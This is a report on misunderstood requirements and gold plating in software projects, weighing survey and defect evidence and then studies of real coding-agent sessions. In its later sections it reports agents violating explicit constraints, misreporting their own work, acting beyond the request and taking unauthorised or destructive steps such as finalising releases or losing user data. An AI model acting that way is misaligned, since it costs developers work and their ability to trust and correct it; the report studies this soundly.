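# Misunderstood requirements and gold plating in software projects, and what they teach about supervising AI agents

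## What requirements, misreadings and gold plating are

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a client needs from a program, writing it down, checking it with the client and keeping it up to date as the project goes on. Two of the faults it is meant to prevent are building something other than what the client meant, often after misreading a requirement, and adding things the client never asked for, which engineers call gold plating. Both faults now also arise when people give programming work to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves to carry out a software task.

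### From a need to a delivery

A requirement is something the finished software must do, or a condition it must meet, because someone needs it. *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 2004) quotes a broader definition from the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, which covers a capability that a user needs, a capability that a system must have to satisfy a contract or standard, and the document that records either one. To keep the document separate from the requirements, this report calls it the specification. The builder works from the specification, which can misstate the requirements.

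In an invented example, a shop owner asks on 10 March for "an export of last month's orders for the accountant". An export is a file of records copied out of the shop's software. The builder may be a contractor or a coding agent.

The owner's need goes through four steps before it becomes the file on the accountant's screen, and meaning can be lost at each. In the first step, the need becomes a request. The owner needs the accountant to get the books right, but asks for a file, which is already a solution. Easterbrook (2004) observes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that clients who are asked what they need often describe how they think the new system should work. The request also leaves out whatever the owner finds too obvious to mention.

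Next, someone turns the request into a specification, even if only in their head, and ambiguous words cause trouble. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. In airline software, "flight" seems clear until somebody asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. "Orders" is ambiguous in the same way, and "last month" is almost as ambiguous. Berry draws this step as a wavy line, more haphazard than the later steps to design and code, and harder than people think.

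Programmers introduce ordinary errors when they turn a specification into a program. They also have to settle every detail that the specification leaves open, and may not notice that they are making a choice. Once delivered, the software may be used in circumstances that its builder did not have in mind. Easterbrook imagines a password-operated door lock that works well in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves, but fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Clients also usually think of other things the software should do once they see an early version.

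Easterbrook draws two principles from this, which are in tension. The first is that it is worth describing the problem separately from the solution, because this lets people ask whether they are solving the right problem. The second is that nobody can fully separate the two in practice, because people come to understand the problem partly by trying to solve it. Some teams react by freezing the requirements early, and risk delivering something that is useless by the time it is ready. Others write nothing down, and risk never converging on a useful product. Work with coding agents is closer to the second approach. According to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely give an agent a complete specification at the start, and instead refine the request turn by turn as they see what the agent produces. The initial request is therefore often the only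 specification the agent has when it starts work.

### How a program can pass its tests and still be wrong

Jackson's account of the gap between specification and requirement is short enough to write in symbols. Let R be the requirement, a condition that the client wants to hold in the world. Let E be the facts about the world that hold whatever the software does. S is the specification, in a narrower sense than the everyday one: it mentions only events and states that the software shares with the world, such as a button press or a motor switching on. The specification is adequate when

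E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S by reasoning alone, with no further knowledge of the world. Software seldom touches R directly. A lift controller can switch a motor and read a sensor, and its designers count on facts about motors and lift shafts to get the car to the right floor. If one of the facts in E is false, the software can satisfy S perfectly and R can still fail.

Easterbrook uses an example from Jackson. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the requirement is that it should work only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software cannot detect whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can receive pulses from sensors on the wheels. The specification is therefore to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel pulses are on. Two assumptions connect this specification to the requirement: the pulses are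 on exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

A tester can run that software with pulses and without, and it will pass every time. But the second assumption is false. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway, crashed and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, and his one-line rule is a textbook simplification. Still, no amount of testing against such a rule would expose the error, because the people who wrote the rule were mistaken about how wheels behave.

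Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that the software matches its specification. Easterbrook's definition also includes checking that the specification would meet the requirements if the assumptions about the world were true. Validation checks that the team is building the right thing, which means that it has found all the relevant requirements and that its beliefs about the world are correct. Testers can automate much of the comparison between program and specification, and the result need not depend on anyone's opinion. Validation always involves judgment, since two people can disagree about what the client needs or about what is true.

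The export can fail in the same way as the thrust control, with less at stake. Suppose the builder specifies a file with one line per February order, showing the date and total, and writes tests that count the lines and add up the totals. All the tests pass, but the accountant needs the sales tax in its own column and can't use the file. When one builder writes the specification, code and tests from a single understanding of the request, passing every test is evidence that the three agree with each other, but not that they meet the owner's needs.

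### Five faults and the checks that suit them

"That isn't what I wanted" can be a complaint about any of five things.

| Fault | Example | A check that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is missing | The owner never mentions that the accountant needs the sales tax separately. | Questions before the work starts, including questions to the accountant |
| The builder misreads it | The owner means February; the builder exports the thirty days up to 10 March. | Teach-back: the builder explains the request in their own words and the owner corrects them |
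| The client changes it later | On 12 March the owner decides that the file should include refunds. | A dated record of what the two agreed, and a way to amend it |
| The builder understands it and disregards it | The owner has asked for a file without customer names; the builder knows this and includes them. | Inspection of the file against each stated condition, or a technical barrier that prevents the breach |
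| The builder adds something | The file arrives with a page of sales charts. | Traceability: a recorded link from each part of the work to the requirement it serves |

A check aimed at the wrong problem wastes effort. A builder can repeat a request back perfectly without either party thinking of the sales tax. Asking more questions at the start won't stop a builder who knows the condition from breaking it.

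Researchers who study coding agents draw similar distinctions. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and recorded a breakdown wherever the developer visibly pushed back. They list acting on a wrong interpretation, violating an explicit constraint and going beyond the stated scope as separate categories. *SWE-chat* (2026), another study of real sessions, covers the client's side by sorting users by their behaviour. Its "vague requesters" omit requirements and leave those decisions to the agent, while its "mind changers" change the goal mid-session.

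The categories in the table can overlap. In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent took it to mean infinite scrolling. The agent misread the request, but the developer had left the point open. The researchers trace many misreadings to underspecified requests, which leave open a choice that matters to the person making them. The same event can therefore be described as a missing detail or as a misreading, and the client and the builder will probably prefer different descriptions.

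Ignoring a requirement and adding unrequested work can look identical in the finished product. In another episode, a developer wanted a minimal database change, allowing one column to hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues count this as a violated constraint because the developer had explicitly limited the change, though someone who saw only the result would call it gold plating. Which fault it is depends on what the client said earlier, which is one reason to keep a record of it.

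With a written record, people can also tell a misreading from a change of mind. An owner who says on 12 March "I meant refunds as well" may be correcting the builder or asking for something new, and may not remember which.

It is hard to say whether an agent has understood a requirement. A contractor can at least admit to having known the rule. Some agents in the study kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them more than once to stop. We can tell from the log of such a session only that the developer stated the rule and the agent broke it, so whether the agent understood the rule in any real sense is an open question. The answer matters less than one might think for choosing how to check the agent's work, because the rule was already explicit and clearer wording alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

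### Gold plating, scope creep and forgotten work

Gold plating means adding features or refinements that nobody requested and that are not worth their cost. *Software Development's Classic Mistakes 2008* (2010), a white paper from Construx, the consultancy founded by the software author Steve McConnell, describes two versions. In developer gold-plating, programmers who want to try a new technology, or who have seen a slick feature in another product, build it whether or not their own product requires it. In requirements gold-plating, someone adds or expands requirements without a clear business reason, and Construx blames end users as well as developers for this. When a user does it, the strict definition no longer fits because somebody requested the extras, and fixing the problem is up to the client more than the builder.

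Scope creep is growth of the agreed work after the start, whether the client or the builder causes it. *Developing Software Beyond Customer Needs and Plans* (Bianchi, Marzi and colleagues, 2019) uses a distinction from earlier work by Shmueli and Ronen that helps separate scope creep from gold plating. Some excess work goes beyond what the customer needs, and some goes beyond what the team planned. Either can occur alone. A builder who writes a useless feature into the plan on the first day has gold-plated without any scope creep. If the owner asks for refunds on 12 March and the accountant does need them, the work has grown, but the addition isn't gold plating. The paper also mentions a pinball game hidden in Microsoft Word, which is beyond the needs of a word processor's users even if it was planned.

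Necessary work that the client forgot to mention is harder to tell from gold plating, because in both cases the builder does something that is not in the request. *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* treats gold plating as specifying a product beyond the actual needs of the customer or the market. By that definition, work the customer needs is not gold plating, even if the request leaves it out. For example, in a common type of export file, commas separate the columns, and a comma inside a customer's name can push every later figure on that line into the wrong column. The owner will not have mentioned these commas or asked for sales charts, but handling the commas is part of the job and adding charts probably isn't.

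In Coding Horror's *Gold Plating*, the programmer Jeff Atwood objects that McConnell's definition would make all refactoring gold plating. Refactoring means rewriting code so that it is easier to maintain without changing what it does. It takes time and gives users nothing they can see, but code that nobody refactors stops being maintainable. This objection works against any test based on what users notice. It has less force against a test based on what the owner needs, since an owner who will want changes next year needs code that somebody can change. Even then, it is unclear where refactoring stops and gold plating begins, a question Atwood asks but does not answer.

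Extras are sometimes worth their cost. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a margin in the design can absorb a market change that would otherwise force expensive rework, and that some features ahead of their time later became standard. Whether an addition was worthwhile can therefore depend on events after delivery. The builder can only guess beforehand, and the client, who knows the business and pays for the work, is usually better placed to make that guess.

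### The coding agent as a builder

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and change a project's files, run commands, and act on the results without a person typing each instruction. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. Some agents work inside a programmer's editor and others from the command line.

Of the arrangements the shop owner already knows, hiring a contractor is the closest to using an AI agent. Both the contractor and the agent come from outside, start from the owner's words and make many small decisions that the owner never sees. Both can deliver something plausible but wrong and say it is finished. Tang and colleagues describe agents' inaccurate reports on their own work as another recurring breakdown.

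The differences affect which checks are worth doing. An agent may produce the export in minutes where a contractor would need a day, and running the task again costs little. A wrong first version is therefore easy to discard if someone notices it is wrong, but noticing still takes as much of the owner's time. Unlike an agent, a contractor on a fixed price also pays for their own misreadings, which gives them a good reason to call and ask.

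Contractors and agents also differ in what they know. A contractor who spends a week in the shop's office picks up things nobody would think to write down, such as what the accountant complained about last year. An agent has the request, the project's files and whatever else somebody supplies. It can read those files faster than a contractor, and might find an old export script that answers half the questions, but it has no access to what the office staff know and never recorded.

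An AI agent may also start each session with no memory of the last one, unless the user or the tool saves notes and supplies them again. A correction the owner makes on Monday may need repeating on Tuesday. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns persist across adjacent sessions on the same project. Lost corrections could explain this, but so could a vague client or difficult code.

Easterbrook argues that perfecting a specification is not always worth the expense. The expense is easy to justify for a large safety-critical system, but a much less rigorous description may be more appropriate for many other kinds of software. More work falls into this second group when redoing it takes little time or money. But redoing the work doesn't reverse consequences outside the program. If the accountant has already filed a tax return from the wrong file, the owner can have a correct export in five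 minutes but will still have to amend the return.

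## How far misread requirements explain failed software projects

Advocates of careful requirements work often say that misunderstood requirements are a leading cause of failed projects. Writers have long turned for figures on failure to *CHAOS* (1995), a report by the Standish Group, an American consultancy, on a survey it ran in 1994. Robert Glass noted in a 2006 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that most papers describing a "software crisis" cite this one source. It ranks causes of failure, but the ranking is weaker evidence about misunderstanding than its reputation suggests.

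### What the executives in the CHAOS survey blamed

Standish surveyed 365 IT executives in companies and government bodies, who represented 8,380 applications, and held four focus groups with 41 executives. It counted a project as a success if it finished on time and on budget with all the features initially specified. A "challenged" project went into operation but ran late and over budget and had fewer features than planned. An "impaired" project was cancelled during development. By these definitions, 16.2% of projects succeeded, 52.7% were challenged and 31.1% were impaired.

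All three definitions compare the project with its original plan, so they are poor tests for a misread requirement. Suppose the specification in the shop example leaves out the sales tax column, and the contractor delivers the export on time, at the agreed price and with every specified feature. Standish would count the project as a success, though the accountant can't use the file. If the contractor instead notices the omission halfway through and delivers a working file a week late, the project no longer counts as a success.

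Standish asked the executives what they thought causes projects to be challenged and what causes them to be impaired. The table shows the answers that relate to requirements, with some others for comparison.

| Factor | Challenged projects | Cancelled projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of user input or involvement | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| Incomplete requirements | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Changing requirements | 11.8% | 8.7% |
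| Lack of executive support | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Lack of resources | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Unrealistic expectations | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Unclear objectives | 5.3% | not listed |
| Other | 23.0% | 9.9% |

The first three rows add up to about 37% of the responses for challenged projects and 34% for cancelled ones. Requirements problems in general therefore make up a large share, but none of the factors is misunderstanding. Incomplete and changing requirements are different problems from misread requirements, and a lack of user input can cause either a missing requirement or a misread one. "Unclear objectives" comes closest, at 5.3%, but it could also mean that the client had not decided what the project was for.

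The percentages are shares of responses, so the second row does not mean that incomplete requirements caused 13.1% of the cancellations. Standish collected general opinions about causes and did not publish a cause for each project.

Standish's own case studies fit the ranking only loosely. It blamed the collapse of CONFIRM, a $165 million reservation system for hotels and car rental, partly on incomplete and constantly changing requirements and a lack of user involvement. But it counted a project at Banco Itamarati, a Brazilian bank, as a success despite marking it "no" for a clear statement of requirements. Standish scored both projects after it knew how they had ended. One insurance project manager told Standish that his team delivered an application two years late, when the users no longer needed it because they had stopped selling the product more than a year earlier. That could have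 happened without anyone misreading the requirements.

### Which criticisms affect the ranking of causes

The best-known criticisms of CHAOS concern its failure figures. Standish reported an average cost overrun of 189%, but *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) found that Standish's publications described this figure in three inconsistent ways. In one description, projects overran their estimates by 189%, while in another they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of only 89%. A recalculation from Standish's own breakdown of overruns also came out near 89%. Even 89% is high compared with the average of 33% or 34% in the three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 that the paper used for comparison. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, found that 60–80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, typically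 by 30–40%.

Standish's later figures raised more doubts. The average overrun it reported fell from 189% in 1994 to 142% in 1996 and 69% in 1998, an improvement that Jørgensen and Moløkken found hard to believe. Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, and his colleagues were also worried about the first drop. According to InfoQ, an online magazine for software developers, they held back the 1996 survey while they investigated, partly because project failures had risen from 31% to 40% over the same two years.

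Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 projects. They objected that the definitions measure only how well a project kept to its first estimate, and only in one direction. A manager who doubles every estimate will therefore have more projects counted as successes, even if the software is no better.

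These points weaken the claim that most projects fail, but they barely affect the ranking of causes, because executives could be right about why projects go wrong even if Standish exaggerated how often they do.

The ranking is more vulnerable to a criticism of how Standish found its cases. Jørgensen and Moløkken noticed that a later edition of CHAOS says the 1994 survey went to a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". Glass pointed out that a survey of failure stories will report a lot of failure. He compared it with a government study that people cited throughout the 1980s as proof of a software crisis, until one researcher reread it and saw that it covered only projects already known to be failing. Glass added that nobody knows how much of the CHAOS data came from this request.

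If much of it did, the causes are affected as well as the rates. An executive describing a failed project will probably remember whether the users came to meetings, but may never have learned that a programmer took "last month" to mean the last thirty days. People also tend to explain failures in familiar terms, and "we never had proper requirements" is one of the most familiar explanations in the industry.

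Standish's secrecy about its method also makes the ranking hard to interpret. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had selected projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. Outside researchers therefore can't tell whether the executives chose causes from a prepared list or gave them in their own words. If Standish supplied the list, misunderstanding may be missing from the ranking only because it wasn't an option. The ranking could still be roughly right, but it needs support from a survey with a published method.

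### What practitioners told NaPiRE

Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) is a series of surveys that university researchers began in 2012, with the questionnaire and data made public. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses the 2014–15 round. The researchers invited one representative from each company, or from each independent unit of a large company. Of the 354 organisations that started the questionnaire, 228 finished it, in ten countries. Respondents chose the five problems most critical in their experience from a list of 21 drawn from earlier research. They then described the causes and effects of each in their own words, and said which they considered a major cause of project failure.

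The table below lists the ten most cited problems. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of those citing each problem who also linked it to failure.

| Problem | Cited by | Tied to failure by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 | 39% |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 | 48% |
| Moving targets (changing goals or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 | 51% |
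| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 | 33% |
| Communication flaws within the team | 62 (27%) | 25 | 40% |
| Stakeholders who confuse requirements with known solutions | 56 (25%) | 10 | 18% |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 | 53% |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 | 34% |
| Weak access to customer needs | 42 (18%) | 16 | 38% |

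Incomplete requirements came first here and near the top in CHAOS. Changing requirements ranked joint third here and third among challenged projects in CHAOS. The two surveys were done twenty years apart and had different methods and weaknesses, so the similar complaints make it more likely that people who run software projects really do hold these views. Méndez Fernández and colleagues, who consider the CHAOS report seriously flawed, also cite a survey by Verner and colleagues in Australia and the United States, in which the best predictors of project success were good requirements, customer involvement and managing the requirements effectively.

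NaPiRE comes closer than CHAOS to measuring misreading. A third of the companies chose the fourth problem, that requirements are too abstract "and allow for various interpretations". But a vague requirement doesn't always lead to misreading, because the builder may ask what it means or guess correctly. Two other plausible sources of misreading on the list of 21 problems, terminological problems and weak knowledge of the customer's field, didn't make the top ten, and neither did gold plating. Gold plating reached the top five only among medium-sized companies that worked to a fixed plan, where two of the four in the sample chose it. One respondent in that group gave the explanation that "The team believes to be very qualified to understand the business".

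The causes respondents gave have more to do with people and deadlines than with language. Respondents at 18% of companies cited lack of time, and the same share cited inexperience among the staff handling requirements. Weak qualifications followed at 14%, poor communication with the customer and overly abstract requirements at 13% each, and language barriers at 7%. For moving targets, however, about two thirds of the causes given came from outside the project, such as changing business needs and customers who did not know what they wanted.

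Companies named some problems, such as poor communication with the customer, as causes of other problems too, so it isn't clear from their answers where the trouble started. Their explanations may also be self-serving. "Customer is busy and skips meetings" may be true, but the customer was not there to give another account.

The mix of companies also affects the ranking. The respondents are a different group from the American sample in *CHAOS*, but not a balanced one, since Brazil supplied 74 of the 228 responses. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 42% of the Brazilian organisations cited underspecified requirements. The share among the other nine countries is therefore about 29%, which would put underspecified requirements behind lack of time.

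NaPiRE's first round, in 2012 and 2013, brought full responses from 58 companies, and *Invitation to participate international requirements engineering survey* (2017) sought participants for another round in November 2017. *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering* (2020) describes two earlier studies that went beyond ranking and applied Bayesian networks, statistical models of how the likelihood of one thing depends on others, to the survey data. Neither study had evaluated how well its model predicted anything. Even a model that predicted well would be predicting what companies report, and checking whether those reports are right would require examining the software.

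### Safety-critical errors on Voyager and Galileo

Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors on Voyager and Galileo, two NASA spacecraft that explored the outer planets. Engineers had found these errors during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together and tested the whole. Lutz concentrated on the errors with "potentially significant or catastrophic effects", 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

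Lutz traced each error back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, and then to the weakness in the process that had made the mistake likely. For example, a program might send a command in the wrong form because a programmer had misunderstood the specification of an interface, the point where two parts of a system exchange data. The programmer might have misunderstood it because the programmers and the systems engineers communicated poorly.

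About half of the safety-related faults, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were in functions that existed but did not behave as required. In other cases the program left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or used a wrong value for a limit or condition. The main human mistake behind all of these faults was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Interface faults, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from communication errors between the development team and other groups, and seldom from errors within the team.

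This is the best evidence in this section that misunderstanding causes serious defects. But "recognising" a requirement covers more than reading it correctly. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in this group involved a missing requirement, which nobody could have misread. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were also more than twice as likely to be associated with functional faults that affected safety. Misreading in the strict sense accounts for some of the remaining errors, but the percentages don't show how many.

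The interface faults resemble the reverse-thrust example, which also involved a false belief, in that case about wheels. The spacecraft's programmers lacked proper documentation of how the hardware behaved and filled the gaps with wrong assumptions. Some of the missing knowledge may not have been available to anyone at the time. Lutz and Mikulski observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

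Defect records have an advantage over surveys because the errors existed whatever anyone thought of the project. Lutz still had to judge what caused them, but she was classifying particular errors instead of asking for a general impression. Her results may not apply to failed projects, because she studied errors that engineers caught before they could do harm in flight, not the reasons projects collapse. She also found that errors with no bearing on safety came more often from the design phase, so requirements may play a smaller part in ordinary business software than they did in the most dangerous faults on a spacecraft.

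### A failed project with a badly worded specification

A cancelled Dutch project offers a more direct test of one common source of misreading, ambiguity. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) call it Project X in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*. Work on the large data-processing system began in December 2007, with an estimate of 10,000 hours. When the project stopped in May 2009, around 80 people had spent more than 40,000 hours on it, and independent testers had reported over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of these issues.

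The specification was ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers gave a sample of 102 of its 279 requirements to three experienced professionals who did not know the project. Each wrote down what they thought every requirement meant, and then they compared notes. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three of the other 25. Two other reviewers, using a checklist of types of ambiguity, found problems in about 80% of the sample. Between them, the two groups judged 91% of the sampled requirements ambiguous.

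The researchers then checked whether ambiguity had caused 40 of the 109 most serious issues, including five that at first seemed to result from it. They counted an issue only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of another valid reading, and clearer wording could have prevented the disagreement.

One of the 40 issues passed. It concerned a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame", but the contractor and the testers never agreed on what was reasonable. Speeding up the programs took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the overrun.

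In another case, the testers complained that the application lacked the keyboard controls that the requirements called for. The developers had built these controls, but the testers didn't know about them. Both sides had read the requirement the same way, and de Bruijn and Dekkers attributed the complaint to the testers' failure to find the feature.

So the contractor, who had worked on the project for a year and a half, was wrong about why the testers kept rejecting the software. This should lower our confidence in the surveys too, because they consist entirely of such judgments, usually made by people less involved in the project and never checked afterwards.

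Ambiguity did less harm than expected partly because everyone knew about it. The team considered the requirements unclear from the start, held workshops with the customer to clarify them, and produced an elaborate design, though the customer never formally approved it. De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest that ambiguity is most dangerous when a reader settles on one meaning without noticing another. They suspect that a well-regarded specification might do more harm than an obviously bad one, because developers would be less likely to question it. Nobody has tested this on a comparable project, but it would explain why a document with so many possible meanings led to so few disputes about them.

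The study's categories also understate how many issues concerned unwritten requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers filed 27 of the 40 issues under incorrect implementation because the contractor admitted that the software behaved wrongly. When they re-examined 13 of these, they found no written requirement for nine. The testers had wanted something that seemed sensible, and the contractor had accepted the complaint as a bug without much argument. These nine, five issues already classed as missing requirements and one classed as a request for a new feature bring the total to at least 15 of the 40 that concerned things nobody had written down.

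That leaves 18 incorrect implementations that could have involved a written requirement. The researchers checked four of them and did not look at the other 14 again. Some may have been ordinary programming errors. In others, a developer may have misread a clear requirement, which the test for ambiguity would exclude. Misreadings of every kind could therefore account for between one and 19 of the 40 issues.

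One project might be unusual, so Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) collected data on 40 industrial projects for *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*. They found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success, and in a separate analysis of causes they found that ambiguity did not lead to more defects in testing. The team was unlikely to be indifferent to the subject, since it included Daniel Berry, who had co-written the handbook on ambiguity that supplied the checklist for Project X. Forty projects are too few to rule out a modest effect. The result could also mean that teams with a poor specification usually compensate by talking to the client, in which case ambiguity leads to hours of meetings instead of failed projects.

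### What the record supports

The evidence for a cause of trouble is strongest for missing requirements, because both opinion and defect records point to them. Practitioners complain about them more than any other problem on the NaPiRE list, and many of the spacecraft errors and Project X issues involved them. The evidence against changing requirements is weaker. Executives and practitioners both blame them, but neither Lutz nor de Bruijn and Dekkers measured how much damage they did.

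A third of the companies in the NaPiRE survey listed vaguely worded requirements among their worst problems, but the studies that looked for the resulting failures found very few. Both findings could be right if vague wording mainly wastes time and starts arguments, and only occasionally causes defects.

Nobody has a good figure for misreading alone. CHAOS and NaPiRE did not offer it as an answer, and a survey would probably undercount it anyway, because people who misread a requirement often don't know they did. Lutz's records show that misunderstandings can lead even highly capable engineers to make dangerous errors. But her category combines misunderstood requirements with missing ones, and the projects she studied recovered.

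Calling something a leading cause of failure also requires knowing how common it is in projects that succeed, and most of this evidence comes from people describing what went wrong. Many projects evidently survive bad requirements, since 61% of the companies that complained of incomplete requirements did not consider them a major cause of failure. Requirements problems as a whole are among the main reasons practitioners give for failure, and missing requirements do measurable damage. These studies don't establish the narrower claim that projects fail mainly because somebody misread what the client asked for, though it may be true of some projects.

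## How often AI coding agents misread a request

Researchers who studied misreadings in human projects mostly had to ask people afterwards what went wrong. A coding agent session leaves a transcript of what the developer asked for, what the agent did and what the developer typed next. Researchers can search these transcripts for misreadings, but they usually find only the ones the developer noticed and complained about.

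### Counting complaints in real sessions

Tang and colleagues made the largest count of this kind, using 20,574 sessions from two collections that developers had made public: 14,789 that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026, and 5,785 from an early release of the *SWE-chat* data. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, read each session as a whole, because a complaint may only make sense in light of an earlier instruction. The model described each breakdown that the developer had visibly objected to and had to support each description with quotations.

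This produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 had flagged bad practice that the developer didn't mind. In others, it had marked a task as never done, although the agent could have done it outside the visible transcript. A second pass checked each candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118 episodes. Two people read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. The result doesn't seem to depend much on the model, since Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes in a sample of 500 sessions where GPT-5.4 had found 340.

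GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by type of fault, and its labels matched those of human experts 84% of the time. The episodes per 100 sessions in the table are calculated from the published totals.

| Fault | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions | Trend in share, February 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 30 | Rose |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 21 | No clear trend |
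| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 18 | Rose |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 14 | Fell |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 9 | Fell |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 8 | Fell |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2 | No clear trend |

The percentages are shares of episodes in which something had already gone wrong, so 26.95% does not mean that agents misread a quarter of requests. The percentages add up to about 130% because some episodes have more than one label. The third column, which is closer to a frequency, shows about one visible misreading for every five sessions. A session can contain several misreadings, so the share of sessions with at least one is probably lower.

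The count also depends on how much friction a misreading must cause to be included. In *SWE-chat*, which now covers almost 18,000 sessions, users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per hundred developer messages in command-line sessions, although many of those sessions came from the same source. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. *SWE-chat* counts every correction, rejection and report of failure, while Tang and colleagues told their model to record only what had materially impeded the developer, and one episode can include several complaints. Many small misreadings that developers correct in a sentence may therefore be missing from the 16,118.

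### What the transcripts leave out

Developers who fix the code themselves or throw it away leave no complaint to count. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to affect some faults more than others, because people tend to protest when an agent breaks a rule but may correct a small coding error themselves. Their sample also leaves out most private and company projects and favours early adopters who were willing to publish their sessions.

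Misreadings that nobody notices during the session are also absent. In the shop example, the owner might thank the agent for the export and close the session. If the accountant found a week later that there was no sales tax column, the transcript would still show only that the owner was satisfied.

The figure for going beyond the request is probably too low for another reason. In the first pass, GPT-5.4 was instructed not to record "any action the developer did not ask for", and the second pass discarded about 2,060 candidates because they criticised an unrequested action that the developer had not objected to. This was a sensible way to avoid wrongly faulting the agents, but it means that the 10.20% covers only unrequested actions that developers objected to. Researchers have also built benchmarks to test for unrequested actions directly.

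### What the agents misread

GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified instructions. In the pagination case, the developer had asked only "could we paginate?" The agent agreed, and its plan mentioned making the page scrollable. This was a clue that it had misread the request, but it went ahead without waiting to see whether the developer had noticed. When the developer then asked how to get to the next page, the agent explained that there was no need to, because the page loaded more items as the user scrolled.

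The 44.10% figure is less informative than it looks. The labelling rules define a misread intent as a case where "the request left interpretive room" and the agent filled it wrongly, so we would expect nearly all of these cases to involve an underspecified request. GPT-5.4's cause labels also matched the experts' only 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other on only 65% of causes before discussing them. The figure still supports the weaker claim that vague requests are a common source of misreadings.

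Misreading and overreach are also hard to separate. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was "showing landscape". The developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and had only asked for an explanation, but the agent assumed that landscape was a mistake and changed the shape of the slides. It made a change nobody had requested because it mistook a question for an instruction. GPT-5.4 labelled this episode as both misreading and overreach, as it did with 39.29% of the cases of overreach.

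### Costs, corrections and trends

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% damaged the code or the project in a way that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, an agent kept changing a login service's configuration in a way that recreated its store of user accounts, and the developer reported losing user data. Most of the 11 involved an agent doing something it had no authority to do, such as finalising a release without confirmation.

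The severity labels were the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' labels 64% of the time, so the exact split between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain. Serious damage stayed below 2% when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis. But these figures cover only effects visible during the session, and a misreading can do more harm later if nobody catches it.

Only 9.33% of episodes (1,504) ended with a visible fix, partly because people seldom type a message to confirm that a fix worked. In 91.49% of these cases the agent made the fix after the developer complained, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching the agent. They may be right, but the low rate of self-correction is weak evidence for this, because the sample would rarely include misreadings that the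 agent caught before anyone objected.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate fell each month by about eight episodes per thousand developer messages. Agents probably improved, but part of the fall could also come from a change in the mix of sessions, because command-line sessions have a lower rate than sessions inside a programmer's editor and were concentrated in the later months. Violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, but since the total was falling, this doesn't show that either became more frequent. The share of episodes that were misreadings had no significant trend within either kind of session.

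### Failed runs in SWE-RPG

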